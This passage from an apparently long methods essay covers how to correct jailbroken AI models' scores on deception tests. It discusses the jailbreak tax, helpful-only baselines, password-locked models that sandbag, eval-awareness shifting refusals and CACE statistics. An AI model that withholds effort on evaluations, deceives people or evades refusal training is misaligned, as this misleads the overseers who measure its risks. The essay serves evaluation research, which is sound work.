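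A gain of that size could easily outweigh the jailbreak tax. If a willing model would win 40% of games unaided and better tactics would raise that to 60%, a 25% tax would lower it to 45%. The score would still overstate the model's unaided skill, even though the jailbreak had reduced its capability. That is an error if the score is meant to measure unaided skill, but 45% may be the more useful number for judging the risk of misuse, because someone misusing the model could supply the same tactics.

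Jailbreaking a model through further training can also add skill. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* found that training models on dialogues graded for deception made their lies succeed more often but did not clearly change how often they lied when they had an incentive. An evaluator who trained a model this way to overcome its reluctance might also teach it to lie more successfully.

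Encouraging a model to deceive can also make it lie too much. When Ying and colleagues had pairs of bidders question each other over several rounds, explicit permission to deceive increased the number of deceptive claims in all seven pairings. The reported win rate fell in six of them and stayed the same in the seventh. The largest falls were 14 points, in one case from 80% to 66%. With only 50 scenarios, a single fall of that size could be due to chance, but the consistency across pairings suggests the extra lies didn't help.

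If a persona prompt has this effect, the model will score below its actual skill because it has adopted a bad strategy, even though it has lost no ability. As with withheld effort, a harmless control task might miss this, because the model would have no reason to tell lie after lie there.

But Ying and colleagues seem to have given both bidders permission to deceive, so clumsier lies may not be the only cause of the change in win rate. Each bidder also faced a more deceptive opponent, and the client had to choose between two less credible offers. The same problem arises whenever all the players share a prompt.

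Four Bridges shows how strongly a shared prompt can affect the listeners. At first, at least one other player entered the bad room in 88% of the runs where the informed player behaved honestly. After a sentence in the shared prompt told everyone that one player knew which room was bad, this happened in 1 of 229 honest runs. The informed players also gave clearer warnings after the change, but clear warnings alone had rarely worked before, when at least one player entered the bad room in 81% of the runs where the informed player named it outright.

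In a deception game, a jailbreak shared by all players might make the impostor's opponents worse at noticing contradictions, so the impostor could win more often despite telling worse lies. The jailbreak could also make the opponents more suspicious, for example if its text emphasises deceit. The impostor's win rate would then make the capability loss look larger than it is. To measure how the jailbreak affects the impostor, an evaluator needs opponents whose prompts stay the same.

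### Ratings that hide a shared loss

Relative ratings such as Elo describe how a model performs against the others in the pool, so if a jailbreak weakens all of them equally, the ratings stay the same and don't show the loss.

The table gives an invented example with two models, X and Y, whose true strengths are on the Elo scale. For simplicity, each model is equally good at lying and catching liars. The last column shows how X would do against an opponent rated 1500 that never receives the jailbreak.

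| Effect of the jailbreak | X's strength | Y's strength | X's expected win rate against Y | X's expected win rate against the fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 1600 | 1500 | 64% | 64% |
| Both lose 200 points | 1400 | 1300 | 64% | 36% |
| X loses 50 points, Y loses 200 | 1550 | 1300 | 81% | 57% |

An evaluator who has only the games between X and Y can estimate the gap between them but not their absolute strengths. If the ratings are set to average 1500, X is rated 1550 and Y 1450 before the jailbreak, and they get the same ratings afterward even though each has lost 200 points. The evaluator can tell that X has become much worse only from the games against the fixed opponent.

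Unequal losses can be even more misleading. If X loses 50 points of skill and Y loses 200, X's Elo rating rises from 1550 to 1625, even though X is now a worse liar. A strong model's rating could plausibly rise this way under a jailbreak, since jailbreaks reduced the weaker Claude models' performance on biology questions much more than the stronger models'.

Kao and colleagues' Mafia detector is closer to a fixed measure, because the same outside model reads every transcript. If a jailbreak made every mafia player easier to identify, the detector's accuracy could rise even if the win rates didn't change. But the detector still depends partly on the other players, because the transcripts include their accusations and questions. A jailbreak that made them ask worse questions could give the detector less evidence.

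## Experiments that can measure the shortfall in a deception test

An evaluator with only jailbroken scores cannot tell how much skill the jailbreak removed, however many games the model plays. To find out, the evaluator has to change one thing at a time, such as the jailbreak text, the model's willingness to deceive, or its training.

### Two models and two prompts

The most direct experiment uses the standard model and a helpful-only version of it. Each plays the same game twice, once with a plain role instruction and once with the jailbreak added. The scores in this table are invented.

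| Model | Plain role instruction | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 60% | 45% |
| Standard | 12% | 34.5% |

The helpful-only model does not refuse, so its fall from 60% to 45% should come from the jailbreak text. The jailbreak tax is (60 − 45) / 60, or 25%.

The standard model's scores don't show this loss of skill because the jailbreak also makes the model attempt deception more often, which has a larger effect on the score. The score nearly triples under the jailbreak but remains 25.5 points below the helpful-only model's 60%. If both models have the same skill and 10% of games succeed without an attempt, the score formula implies that the standard model attempts to deceive in about 4% of games under the plain instruction and 70% under the jailbreak.

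The evaluator can also check whether the 25% correction applies to the standard model. When the jailbroken standard model attempts to deceive, it should succeed about 45% of the time, as the jailbroken helpful-only model does. If it succeeds only 35% of the time, the 25% correction is too small. The model may be withholding effort, or the jailbreak may do more damage to a model that objects to the task.

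This check requires the evaluator to label attempts in all four conditions, because a jailbreak can stop even a willing model from attempting the task, for instance by drawing its attention away from the game's instructions. If the helpful-only model attempted only 90% of its jailbroken games, it would score 41.5% and the tax would appear to be 31%.

The experiment also needs many games. With 200 games in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the 25% tax runs from about 9% to 38%. Using the same starting positions and opponents in every condition reduces the noise. Casey and colleagues balanced the 392 runs in each condition of Four Bridges so that every model faced the same mix of opponents. An evaluator could do the same and keep the jailbreak out of the opponents' prompts.

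The agent test in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* already covers half of this experiment, with a helpful-only model doing biology tasks with and without jailbreaks. A deception version would replace the biology tasks with a game and add the standard model.

### Whether the helpful-only model is a fair stand-in

The 60% is a good estimate of the standard model's willing-model skill only if willingness is the sole difference between the two versions, which may not be the case. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examines unintended effects of helpful-only training. Such training might make a model lie more boldly or less carefully than the standard model would if it were willing.

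*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) suggests testing a version of the model that has had only instruction training, because later training usually suppresses manipulation. But that version would lack any skills the later training added. If a developer has several helpful-only versions from different stages of training, the best choice is the one closest to the released model.

An evaluator can compare the two versions' abilities by giving both tasks that neither refuses, such as arguing for a true claim or remembering which player was in which room. If the helpful-only version does noticeably worse, its 60% score is probably too low. The 25% tax may still be usable, because it comes from comparing the helpful-only model with itself. But weaker models tend to lose more capability under a jailbreak, so a large difference in ability would make the tax unreliable too.

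Most outside evaluators can't run this experiment on a leading commercial model, but some government testers have had the necessary access. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute test models without guardrails during work on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. The institute has also credited OpenAI and Anthropic with giving it in-depth access. But developers can refuse access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic did not let the institute test that model before its release in September 2026, although it gave similar US organisations access.

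### Harmless versions of the same game

An evaluator without a helpful-only model can give the standard model a harmless game that it will play without a jailbreak. Nikolić and colleagues used UnicornMath as this kind of counterpart to EvilMath. In a deception test, the harmful game might have the model play a fraudster who hides from three investors which of four accounts is empty. In the harmless game, it would play a host who hides from three guests which of four rooms contains a surprise party. Both games would have the same number of players, pattern of clues and time for questions.

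Suppose the model fools the guests in 58% of games without the jailbreak and 44% with it. The tax is then a relative drop of 24%, measured on the same model the evaluator wants to assess. But like any harmless control task, the party game can't detect withheld effort.

The two stories may also differ in difficulty, since investors might ask harder questions than party guests even if the rules are identical. The best check is to find a model that plays both games willingly and compare its scores without a jailbreak. If it fools 60% of the guests but only 40% of the investors, the evaluator needs to revise the stories before using one to correct the other.

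It can be hard to guess which details matter. The sentence that sharply cut deception in Four Bridges told everyone only that one player knew which room was bad. Telling the informed player instead that the bad room was permanently fatal seems a much more serious change, but when Casey and colleagues tried it, only one model's behaviour shifted. These results concern whether models deceive, not how well. Still, an evaluator who made two stories equally serious but accidentally changed what the players knew about one another could get a difference much larger than the tax.

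Timing can also matter. Four Bridges gives players 35 seconds to talk, then another 35 seconds in which they can both talk and choose rooms. The game runs in real time, so slower models send fewer messages. A jailbreak that adds thousands of tokens, or makes the model think for longer, could leave it with fewer turns even if its messages are as good as before. A game in which players take turns avoids this problem.

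Researchers can also keep the original game and give the jailbreak text to players with honest roles. A villager in Werewolf has no reason to refuse but still has to follow the discussion, remember who said what and speak convincingly. If the text makes villagers contradict themselves more often, it probably does the same to werewolves.

The loss may differ in size between deceiving and detecting deception. Milkowski and Weninger note that earlier studies often found reasoning models better at producing deception than at detecting it. The opposite can also happen, as *Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows with its Werewolf tournaments. One agent did well as the villagers but struggled as the werewolves, who have to deceive the others, because its play was too aggressive and inconsistent.

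The size of the measured loss also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose a villager faces eight other players, three of them werewolves, and the jailbreak lowers the villager's share of correct votes from 70% to 63%. That is a 10% loss in accuracy. But random voting would be right 37.5% of the time, so the villager has lost 22% of its advantage over guessing. Neither figure translates directly into a werewolf's win rate.

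A jailbreak written for a liar may also tell the model to mislead people. A model that follows that instruction while playing a villager will sabotage its own side, and the evaluator will mistake this for lost skill. Removing the instruction solves this problem, but the jailbreak is then different from the one in the original test. For these reasons, the honest-role test is better for finding out whether a jailbreak reduces the model's skill than for calculating how much to correct the deception score.

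### Training instead of prompting

Further training can make a model willing to deceive without jailbreak text in its prompt. An evaluator with access to a model's weights can use such training to make a substitute for a developer's helpful-only version. But the training can damage the model, and the amount of damage depends on the method.

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, removed refusals from two small open models by training them to imitate harmful answers, training them with rewards for complying, or editing their weights directly. All three methods produced almost the maximum score for harmful compliance. The table shows average accuracy on five tests of science knowledge and common sense, calculated from their results.

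| Model | Original | Reward training | Direct edit | Imitation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.9% | 63.1% | 59.3% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.8% | 65.6% | 69.2% | 50.6% |

Imitation training harmed both models the most and reduced Llama's accuracy by more than a quarter. Reward training improved Qwen's average but lowered Llama's, so an evaluator can't assume that a method that preserves one model's capability will preserve another's. Someone who used the imitation-trained Llama as the willing baseline might mistake the harm done by training for poor lying ability in the original model.

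Ordinary ability tests can miss other changes. The reward-trained models also claimed to have completed actions unavailable to them and made up information about things that don't exist. In a deception game, this tendency could lead them to tell more lies without making the lies more believable.

The refusals may also return. When Kabir and Tiganj asked the reward-trained Qwen model to reflect on safety before answering, its average compliance score fell from 5 to 1 on a five-point scale. A jailbreak that mentions safety rules might have a similar effect. The supposedly willing model would then score lower because it was refusing again, and the evaluator would wrongly count that drop as part of the tax.

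### Bringing out hidden skill

Once the model is willing, a few examples of good play might bring out skill that it still isn't showing. To test how well this works, researchers need models whose hidden ability they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then trained these models further without the password and compared the resulting scores with the scores the models got when given the password.

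A single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that required long written answers. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a full answer contains more information than a single letter. Speeches in a deception game are closer to written answers, so a few demonstrations might be enough there.

The demonstrations have to be good, though. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, performance often stayed well below the password score, no matter how many they added. An evaluator who can't write convincing lies, or get another model to write them, might leave much of a model's skill hidden.

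Training without demonstrations, using only a reward for correct answers, recovered most of the ability on coding tasks. It worked much worse on maths, where the locked model produced too few correct answers to learn from. A model that confesses in every game would present the same problem, since it would never tell a successful lie that could be rewarded.

All these models had abilities that the researchers hid on purpose, and a model that is reluctant because of ordinary safety training may respond differently. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, but both kinds eventually unlocked.

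Later work found that training can also raise a model's score above its original ability. In the contest run by Taylor and colleagues, training on one demonstration raised a sandbagging model's score on a hacking test by about 35 points. The password raised it by 13, so around 22 points of the gain came from something other than removing the hidden restriction. One of the normal models gained 10 points on a science test. An evaluator who treated all of these gains as hidden skill would overestimate what the models could do before training.

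Training can also teach a trick that works only in the test. After seeing one winning game of noughts and crosses, most of the models in the contest could win nearly every time by repeating its moves, because the opponent always made the same replies. Similarly, a model in a deception test with a predictable target might learn that one excuse always works, so the evaluator should also test the model on targets that weren't in the demonstrations.

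Training a model only to stop refusing has given mixed results. According to Taylor and colleagues, *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) recovered hidden performance this way. Taylor and colleagues saw no improvement, and scores on most tasks fell. They note that earlier studies often used training examples much closer to the test tasks, which could explain the difference. An evaluator would therefore do better to train on examples of the game itself than on general harmful requests.

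*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* roughly approximated a locked model's unlocked behavior without using the password. The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer, which partly restored the hidden ability with no demonstrations or training. This takes far fewer resources than training, but an evaluator could not tell how much ability was still hidden.

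Password-locked models could also be used to test corrections for jailbroken deception scores. A researcher could train a model to lie badly unless it sees a password, then jailbreak it without the password and correct the resulting score. Comparing the corrected score with the model's score when given the password would show how accurate the correction was. This would mainly test corrections for withheld skill, and a correction that passed might still fail on a model whose reluctance has a different cause.

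### When training adds skill

A model that deceives better after training may have learned something new. Ye and colleagues trained models to play nine-player Werewolf using 331 games in which experienced players had explained their decisions. The training material also included the game's jargon and strategy advice, such as how a werewolf can pose as the seer, a villager who can check other players' roles. The models then played against various other models and learned from moves the researchers had classed as good or bad.

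The trained 72-billion-parameter model won 61% of its games on average across seven opponents, one of them a copy of itself, while GPT-4o averaged 50%. Against experienced human players, the trained model won seven of ten games as the werewolves. The tournament didn't include the original model, so these figures don't show how much the training helped. A separate test on recorded human games compared the model before and after training. The original model identified which side players were on 64% of the time and the trained one 78%, slightly better than the human players' 76%.

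That test measures how well a model reads other players, not how well it lies to them, but the training covered both. Much of the gain probably came from new knowledge, since the models had studied expert play and specialised vocabulary. The trained model's werewolf score would therefore probably overestimate how well the original model would deceive if willing.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) warns that a gain after training does not by itself show that a model has a new capability. It defines elicitation as making a model more reliable at things it could already do. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a formal framework for distinguishing elicitation from the creation of new capabilities. Neither paper provides a ready-made test for deception.

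A harmless game can help separate new skill from reduced reluctance. Suppose training on one demonstration raises the model's score from 60% to 66% in the party game and from 12% to 64% in the fraud game. The model already played the party game willingly, so its 6-point gain there is probably new skill, or at least not the removal of reluctance. Subtracting those 6 points from the 64% fraud score gives an estimate of 58% for what the model would have scored before training if it had been willing. This assumes that the demonstration teaches as much about one game as the other, so it should show a kind of lie that is useful in both.

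### Telling the model that it is a test

The simplest way to avoid the jailbreak tax is to use a milder prompt. For example, an evaluator might tell the model that the game is a test of its abilities, hoping that the model will then try to deceive. One sentence is unlikely to distract the model much, but it might not make the model more willing to deceive, and it could make it less willing.

In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied how a model's beliefs about being tested affect its refusals. They gave 52 harmful requests to Qwen3-32B and, for each request, chose one response whose written reasoning did not mention a test. They then replaced a sentence of that reasoning with one suggesting that the user might be testing something, and had the model continue from there 50 times. The table shows some of the results.

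| What the inserted sentence said the user might be testing | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| No sentence inserted | 42.3% |
| The model's ability to follow complex instructions | 48.8% |
| The model, with nothing more specific | 58.7% |
| Whether the model can generate such content | 61.6% |
| The model's ability to refuse | 70.7% |

The model refused 22 percentage points less often when the sentence mentioned following instructions than when it mentioned refusing. So if an evaluator mentions a test, calling it a test of ability seems better than calling it a test of safety. The exact wording also matters, because one sentence about ability produced more refusals than the general sentence did.

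Refusals were more common after every sentence that mentioned a test than in the original responses. The 42.3% comes from only 52 responses, so its difference from 48.8% could be due to chance. But the refusal rate was lower, at 36.3%, across 16,389 ordinary responses to the same requests that didn't mention a test. Not mentioning a test may therefore work better than the best of these sentences.

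This is indirect evidence about deception games. Zhuang and Aranguri put the sentences in the model's own reasoning, while an evaluator would normally put them in the prompt. The requests were also for seriously harmful material, which a model may treat very differently from a bluff in a game. A small trial with and without the test sentence would show which version gets more attempts from a particular model.

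Mild prompts aren't enough for every model. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) told models that they were taking part in a research study on persuasion. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, but GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted to persuade less than 10% of the time on clearly harmful topics. The researchers didn't compare results with and without the research framing, so the study doesn't show how much it helped. Still, an evaluator using the same prompt could get nearly complete results from one model and hardly any from another.

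If a mild prompt produces some attempts, the evaluator can compare success rates on the same scenarios under the jailbreak. Suppose a model attempts to deceive in 300 of 1,000 scenarios under the mild prompt and succeeds in 180, or 60%. Under the jailbreak, it attempts those 300 and another 400, and succeeds in 315 of the 700, or 45%. Comparing these overall rates gives an apparent tax of 25%. If the model succeeds in 144 of the original 300 under the jailbreak, or 48%, the tax on those scenarios is only 20%. The rest of the apparent loss comes from the additional 400 scenarios, which are harder.

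The 20% is a better estimate because it compares the same scenarios, although it could still be wrong for the 400 scenarios that the model attempted only under the jailbreak. The mild prompt might also make the model put more effort into its lies by telling it about an ability test, in which case part of the 20% would reflect that extra effort and not damage from the jailbreak. Running the harmless game with each prompt, and with no added prompt, would show whether the test sentence has this effect.

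## Statistical correction of a reported deception score

A jailbroken model's deception score can be too low because some runs contain no attempt to deceive, and because the jailbreak makes the other attempts worse. Medical statisticians have a method for handling the runs with no attempt. To correct for the worse attempts, an evaluator can divide the score by one minus the jailbreak tax, which is the fraction of capability lost to the jailbreak.

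### Three estimates from one experiment

Some patients in medical trials don't take the treatment that researchers assign them. Comparing patients who took the treatment with everyone else can mislead, because those who took it may already have been healthier. Researchers therefore often compare everyone assigned to the treatment with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they took it. *Synthetic estimation for the complier average causal effect* (2019) describes the resulting estimate as a "diluted" effect, since it includes people who never took the treatment.

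An evaluator can apply the same analysis to an instruction to deceive. Smith and colleagues had agents try to change an overseer agent's decision, with and without a plain instruction to deceive. The table shows three estimates from their experiment, pooled over six deceiving models and three overseer models.

| Estimate | Question it answers | Result for deception |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the instruction | How much more often does an agent succeed if someone tells it to deceive? | 0.314 |
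| Difference among attempts | How much more often did agents succeed when they attempted deception than in ordinary runs? | 0.343 |
| Complier average causal effect (CACE) | How much does attempting raise success, in runs that attempt only because of the instruction? | 0.417 |

The effect of the instruction is the success rate with the instruction minus the rate without it, counting every run. An evaluator can use this difference to predict what would happen if a user asked the agent to lie, but it is a poor measure of skill because every refusal lowers it.

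The difference among attempts excludes refusals. Of the instructed runs, it includes only those in which the agent made a false claim, later admitted it and followed its other instructions. This filter kept 58% of them, while a similar filter kept 91% of the ordinary runs. The agents' behaviour determined which runs were kept, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

### How the CACE works

The CACE avoids this problem by using every run. Suppose an evaluator could see how each run would have gone both with and without the instruction. Some runs would contain an attempt either way, some would never contain one, and some would contain one only with the instruction. Statisticians call this last group "compliers".

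The calculation assumes monotonicity and exclusion. Monotonicity means that no run would include an attempt without the instruction but not with it. Exclusion means that the instruction affects success only by causing an attempt.

If exclusion holds, the instruction makes no difference to runs that would attempt either way or not at all. Its whole effect comes from the compliers:

effect of the instruction = share of compliers × CACE

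If monotonicity also holds, the share of compliers equals the rise in the attempt rate. Smith and colleagues counted a false claim as an attempt, and the instruction raised the share of runs containing one by 0.753. So

CACE = effect of the instruction / rise in attempt rate = 0.314 / 0.753 = 0.417.

The instruction changed the agent's behaviour in about three-quarters of runs, so its average effect in those runs must be about a third larger than its average effect across all runs.

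Monotonicity is plausible here because only 3.5% of the uninstructed runs contained a false claim, so few could have violated it. However, the uninstructed runs were usually shorter, so the agent had less time to make a false claim.

The exclusion assumption, that the instruction affects success only through lying, is harder to defend. Instructed runs without a false claim still succeeded 18 percentage points more often than comparable uninstructed runs, partly because instructed agents could keep arguing after a rejection. The CACE wrongly includes that gain in the effect of lying. Smith and colleagues estimate that removing the gain would lower the CACE to about 0.36.

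A simple calculation gives the same figure. In 24.7% of runs, the instruction did not change whether the agent attempted deception. An 18-point gain in those runs accounts for 4.4 points of the 31.4-point effect. Subtracting it leaves 27.0 points, and dividing by 0.753, the remaining share of runs, gives 0.36, or 36 points. This calculation doesn't remove any similar gain from the runs in which agents did lie. If the extra chances to argue helped there too, lying itself added less than 36 points.

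The CACE also depends on how an attempt is defined. Counting every false claim as an attempt lowers the CACE because some are honest mistakes. When Smith and colleagues counted only false claims that the agent later admitted, the rise in attempts fell to 0.654 and the CACE rose to 0.480. Removing the gain in runs without an attempt again lowered the CACE to about 0.36, so the adjusted figure depends less on the definition.

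A CACE estimate above 1 is a warning sign, because an attempt cannot raise the success rate by more than 100 percentage points. One pair of models had an estimate of 1.16 with a standard error of 0.06, so the excess is unlikely to be due to chance, and one of the assumptions probably failed.

### Runs that would never contain an attempt

The CACE doesn't cover runs in which the model would refuse or evade even when told to deceive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 69% of its deception runs, while none of the other five models refused in more than 3%. The pooled CACE therefore mostly describes the other five models.

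For Sonnet 4.6 alone, the instruction raised the success rate by only about 4 points, calculated from Smith and colleagues' results for each pair of models. Sonnet made a false claim in 39% of instructed runs. If it rarely made one without the instruction, its CACE would be roughly 10 points (4 divided by 0.39).

This figure isn't a reliable measure of Sonnet's skill. The refusal and false-claim rates add up to more than 100%, so some runs must have contained both, and some of the false claims may have been mistakes. The figure also doesn't show how well Sonnet would have lied in the runs it refused. A similar problem arises in medical trials, where people who take a treatment when told to may differ from those who never would. The statistical model in *On the conditional logistic estimator for repeated binary outcomes* (2007) allows these two groups to have different outcomes even when neither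 receives the treatment.

The success rate in the missing attempts could be anything from 0% to 100%, as with the false claims that GPT-5.6 Sol corrected instead of defending. The CACE cannot narrow this range without an assumption about the runs where attempts are missing.

A low attempt rate also makes the CACE imprecise, because dividing by a small number magnifies sampling error. If the instruction raises the attempt rate by only 10 percentage points, a margin of error of 6 points in its effect becomes 60 points in the CACE. In a similar experiment on threats, Smith and colleagues could not calculate a CACE for any pair with a Claude model as the influencing agent, because those models expressed a threat in at most two of the 600 instructed runs for each pair.

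### Attempts that the jailbreak makes worse

Smith and colleagues used plain instructions, so their estimates contain no jailbreak tax. When there is a tax, the CACE doesn't remove it.

The invented model from the score formula has a willing-model skill of 60% and a jailbreak tax of 25%. Under the jailbreak, it attempts deception in 70% of runs and scores 34.5%. The evaluator also tests it with the jailbreak text but no instruction to deceive, and it makes no attempts but still succeeds in 10% of runs. The CACE is then (34.5 − 10) / 0.70, or 35 points.

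The CACE correctly measures the effect of attempting under the jailbreak, which raises the success rate from 10% to 45%, a gain of 35 points. Without the jailbreak text, attempting would raise it to 60%, a gain of 50 points. The CACE corrects for the missing attempts but not for the jailbreak's damage to the attempts the model did make.

The evaluator in this example kept the jailbreak in both conditions. Comparing runs with and without the jailbreak could give a very misleading CACE. In an earlier example, the jailbreak raised this model's attempt rate from 49% to 70%, but it also reduced the model's skill enough that the score stayed the same.

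The estimated complier average causal effect (CACE) would then be zero, and an evaluator would conclude that trying to deceive makes no difference, even though it greatly improves the model's chances of success. The exclusion restriction fails because the jailbreak affects success even in runs where the model would have attempted deception anyway.

### Dividing by one minus the tax

Correcting for the tax takes one more step:

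willing-model skill = success rate among attempts / (1 − jailbreak tax)

In the example, this gives 45% / 0.75, or 60%. The division applies to the success rate among attempts because Nikolić and colleagues measure the tax only on questions that the jailbroken model answers. Dividing the whole 34.5% score by 0.75 would give 46%, which still includes the effect of missing attempts.

Dividing the CACE itself would also give the wrong answer, about 47 points instead of 50, because the 10% of successes that need no attempt, which the tax doesn't affect, have already been subtracted from it. An evaluator should add the 10 points back, divide, and then subtract them again.

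The corrected score depends heavily on the tax. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found an average loss of 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 on biology questions at maximum thinking effort, which would raise a 45% success rate to about 49%. The 40% average loss in its preliminary agent test would raise the same rate to 75%.

An evaluator who borrows these figures should report a range of 49% to 75%. The midpoint isn't a best estimate, because neither test suggests that the tax on deception lies halfway between the two results. The tests used different tasks and sets of jailbreaks, and neither measured deception.

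Even this range may be too narrow. Individual jailbreaks in the agent test caused losses from 1.7% to 75.6%. Correcting for the smallest loss would raise a 45% success rate to about 46%, while correcting for the largest would raise it to 184%. A willing model cannot succeed more than 100% of the time, so if the division is valid, a 45% success rate among attempts rules out any loss above 55%. This check can exclude some borrowed figures, but it leaves a wide range when the observed score is low.

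The range should also include zero loss. The Anthropic researchers advise against discounting the risk from a jailbroken model without testing the specific combination of model, jailbreak and task. They were concerned that people would rely on the tax to limit misuse. An evaluator who raises a score by assuming a tax makes the same kind of unsupported assumption.

An average loss over many jailbreaks can be misleading even if it was measured on the right model and task. If half of the jailbreaks cause no loss and the other half remove 50% of performance, the average loss is 25%. Correcting a score of 45% for that average would give 60%, when the right answer is either 45% or 90%, depending on which jailbreak was used.

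### Sampling error in a measured tax

Measuring the tax on the deception task itself, for instance with a helpful-only model, produces a point estimate, but that estimate has its own sampling error. If the evaluator measures the score and the tax in separate runs, the errors combine roughly as follows:

(relative error of corrected score)² = (relative error of success rate)² + (relative error of 1 − tax)²

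Relative error here means the standard error divided by the estimate. Suppose a model succeeds in 45% of 700 attempts. The evaluator also runs 200 helpful-only games with the jailbreak and 200 without it, and the success rates are 45% and 60%, which gives an estimated tax of 25%. The relative errors are about 4% for the model's success rate in the 700 attempts and 10% for one minus the tax.

The corrected score is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 74%. Ignoring the error in the estimated capability loss would give an interval from 55% to 65%, which is much too narrow.

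Extra games are more useful for measuring the tax than for measuring the original score. Ten times as many games by the helpful-only model would narrow the interval to about 54–66%, while ten times as many attempts by the standard model would narrow it only to about 50–73%.

When the true tax is small, the estimate will sometimes be negative by chance, as if the jailbreak had improved performance. Replacing negative estimates with zero makes the estimated tax, and therefore the corrected scores, too high on average. An evaluator should keep the negative estimate and use the confidence interval to show the uncertainty.

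### Ceilings and floors

Dividing the reported score by one minus the tax assumes that a jailbreak removes the same fraction of performance at every level of success. This cannot always be true, because if a model succeeds in 85% of attempts under a jailbreak, a 25% tax gives a corrected score of 113%.

An evaluator measured a loss when a willing model's success rate fell from 60% to 45%. The table compares three ways to apply that loss. The last column assumes a constant loss in log-odds, the scale that Costa and Vicente used to model skill in Mafia.

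| Observed success rate | Divide by 0.75 | Add 15 points | Reverse the loss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 35% | 31% |
| 45% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| 85% | 113% | 100% | 91% |

The methods agree only at 45%, where the evaluator measured the loss. Correcting in log-odds never produces a score above 100%, but that doesn't show that jailbreaks reduce deception skill by a constant amount on this scale. The evaluator can avoid much of the problem by measuring the loss in a game where the jailbroken model's success rate is close to the score that needs correcting.

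A corrected score of 113% is impossible, so either the tax estimate is too high, perhaps by chance, or division is the wrong method for this task. Capping the score at 100% would hide the problem.

When the floor is high, correcting the whole score can overcorrect. Suppose an impostor wins 45% of games under a jailbreak, but would win 30% by hiding even if nobody believed anything it said. If the 25% capability loss affects only the 15 points that come from deception, the corrected score is 30 + 15 / 0.75, or 50%. Dividing the whole 45% by 0.75 would give 60%.

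### Choosing the best of many prompts

Evaluators can also try to reduce the shortfall before correcting it, by testing several prompts and keeping the one with the highest score. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* does this with its best-of-ten rule. A prompt that causes less damage reveals more of the model's skill, but the highest score is also likely to be partly due to luck.

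Suppose ten prompts each have a true success rate of 45%. If the evaluator tests each prompt on 100 attempts, chance alone will raise the highest measured rate to about 53% on average. With 1,000 attempts per prompt, it will be about 47%.

Usually some prompts really are better. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how far the best-measured candidate's score exceeds its true value. When the candidates face a fresh set of tests, it becomes

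average overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the average highest value among as many draws from a standard normal distribution as there are candidates. For ten candidates, κ is about 1.54.

If the prompts' true success rates average 45% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and sampling error also has a standard deviation of 5 points, then σ is about 7.1 points and h² is one half. The prompt with the highest measured score will score about 56% on average, but its true success rate will average about 50%. Choosing it reduces the shortfall by about 5 points, though the evaluator will think the reduction is about 11.

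Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) found the same bias in ordinary benchmarks. In *SOTA or Luck?*, they estimated how much luck contributes to the top scores on 14 leaderboards. Their corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks, the correction lowered the two leaders' shared score from 79.2% to 78.3%.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, searched for good prompts for eleven open models on maths and law questions, then compared several ways of reporting the result. When they reported the best prompt's score on the questions used to choose it, the figures were 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value.

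Luck explains only part of that gap, because the reference averages over several prompts, including some worse ones. A cleaner comparison is with their method of repeatedly choosing a prompt on half the questions and scoring it on the other half. Choosing and scoring on the same questions gave scores 0.7 to 0.9 points higher. The bias could be larger in deception tests, because long games are expensive and evaluators may run fewer of them.

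The simplest remedy is to choose a prompt on one set of runs and score it on fresh ones. In the example above, the fresh runs would average about 50%. They should use new starting positions as well as new conversations, since the chosen prompt may have scored highest partly because it suited the original positions. The fresh score is an unbiased estimate for the chosen prompt, but another prompt may still be better, so it tends to underestimate the best the model could do.

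If new runs are too expensive, an evaluator can estimate the bias from the existing ones. Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller random samples of tasks, found the top scorer in each, and measured how much higher it scored on the sample than on the full set. They scaled the average excess to the full number of tasks. To check the method, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The method assumes the tasks are independent, so games that share a starting position would need to stay together in the samples.

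Choosing the best prompt also changes which tax applies. Suppose the model would succeed in 60% of games if it were willing to deceive, and the ten prompts have an average tax of 25%, so their average success rate is 45%. If the chosen prompt's true success rate is about 50%, its tax is only about 16%. Dividing 50% by 0.75 would give 67%, which overestimates the model's skill even if the 50% was measured in fresh runs. The evaluator therefore needs to measure the tax for the chosen prompt, in games not used to choose it.

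## What a corrected score can and cannot rule out

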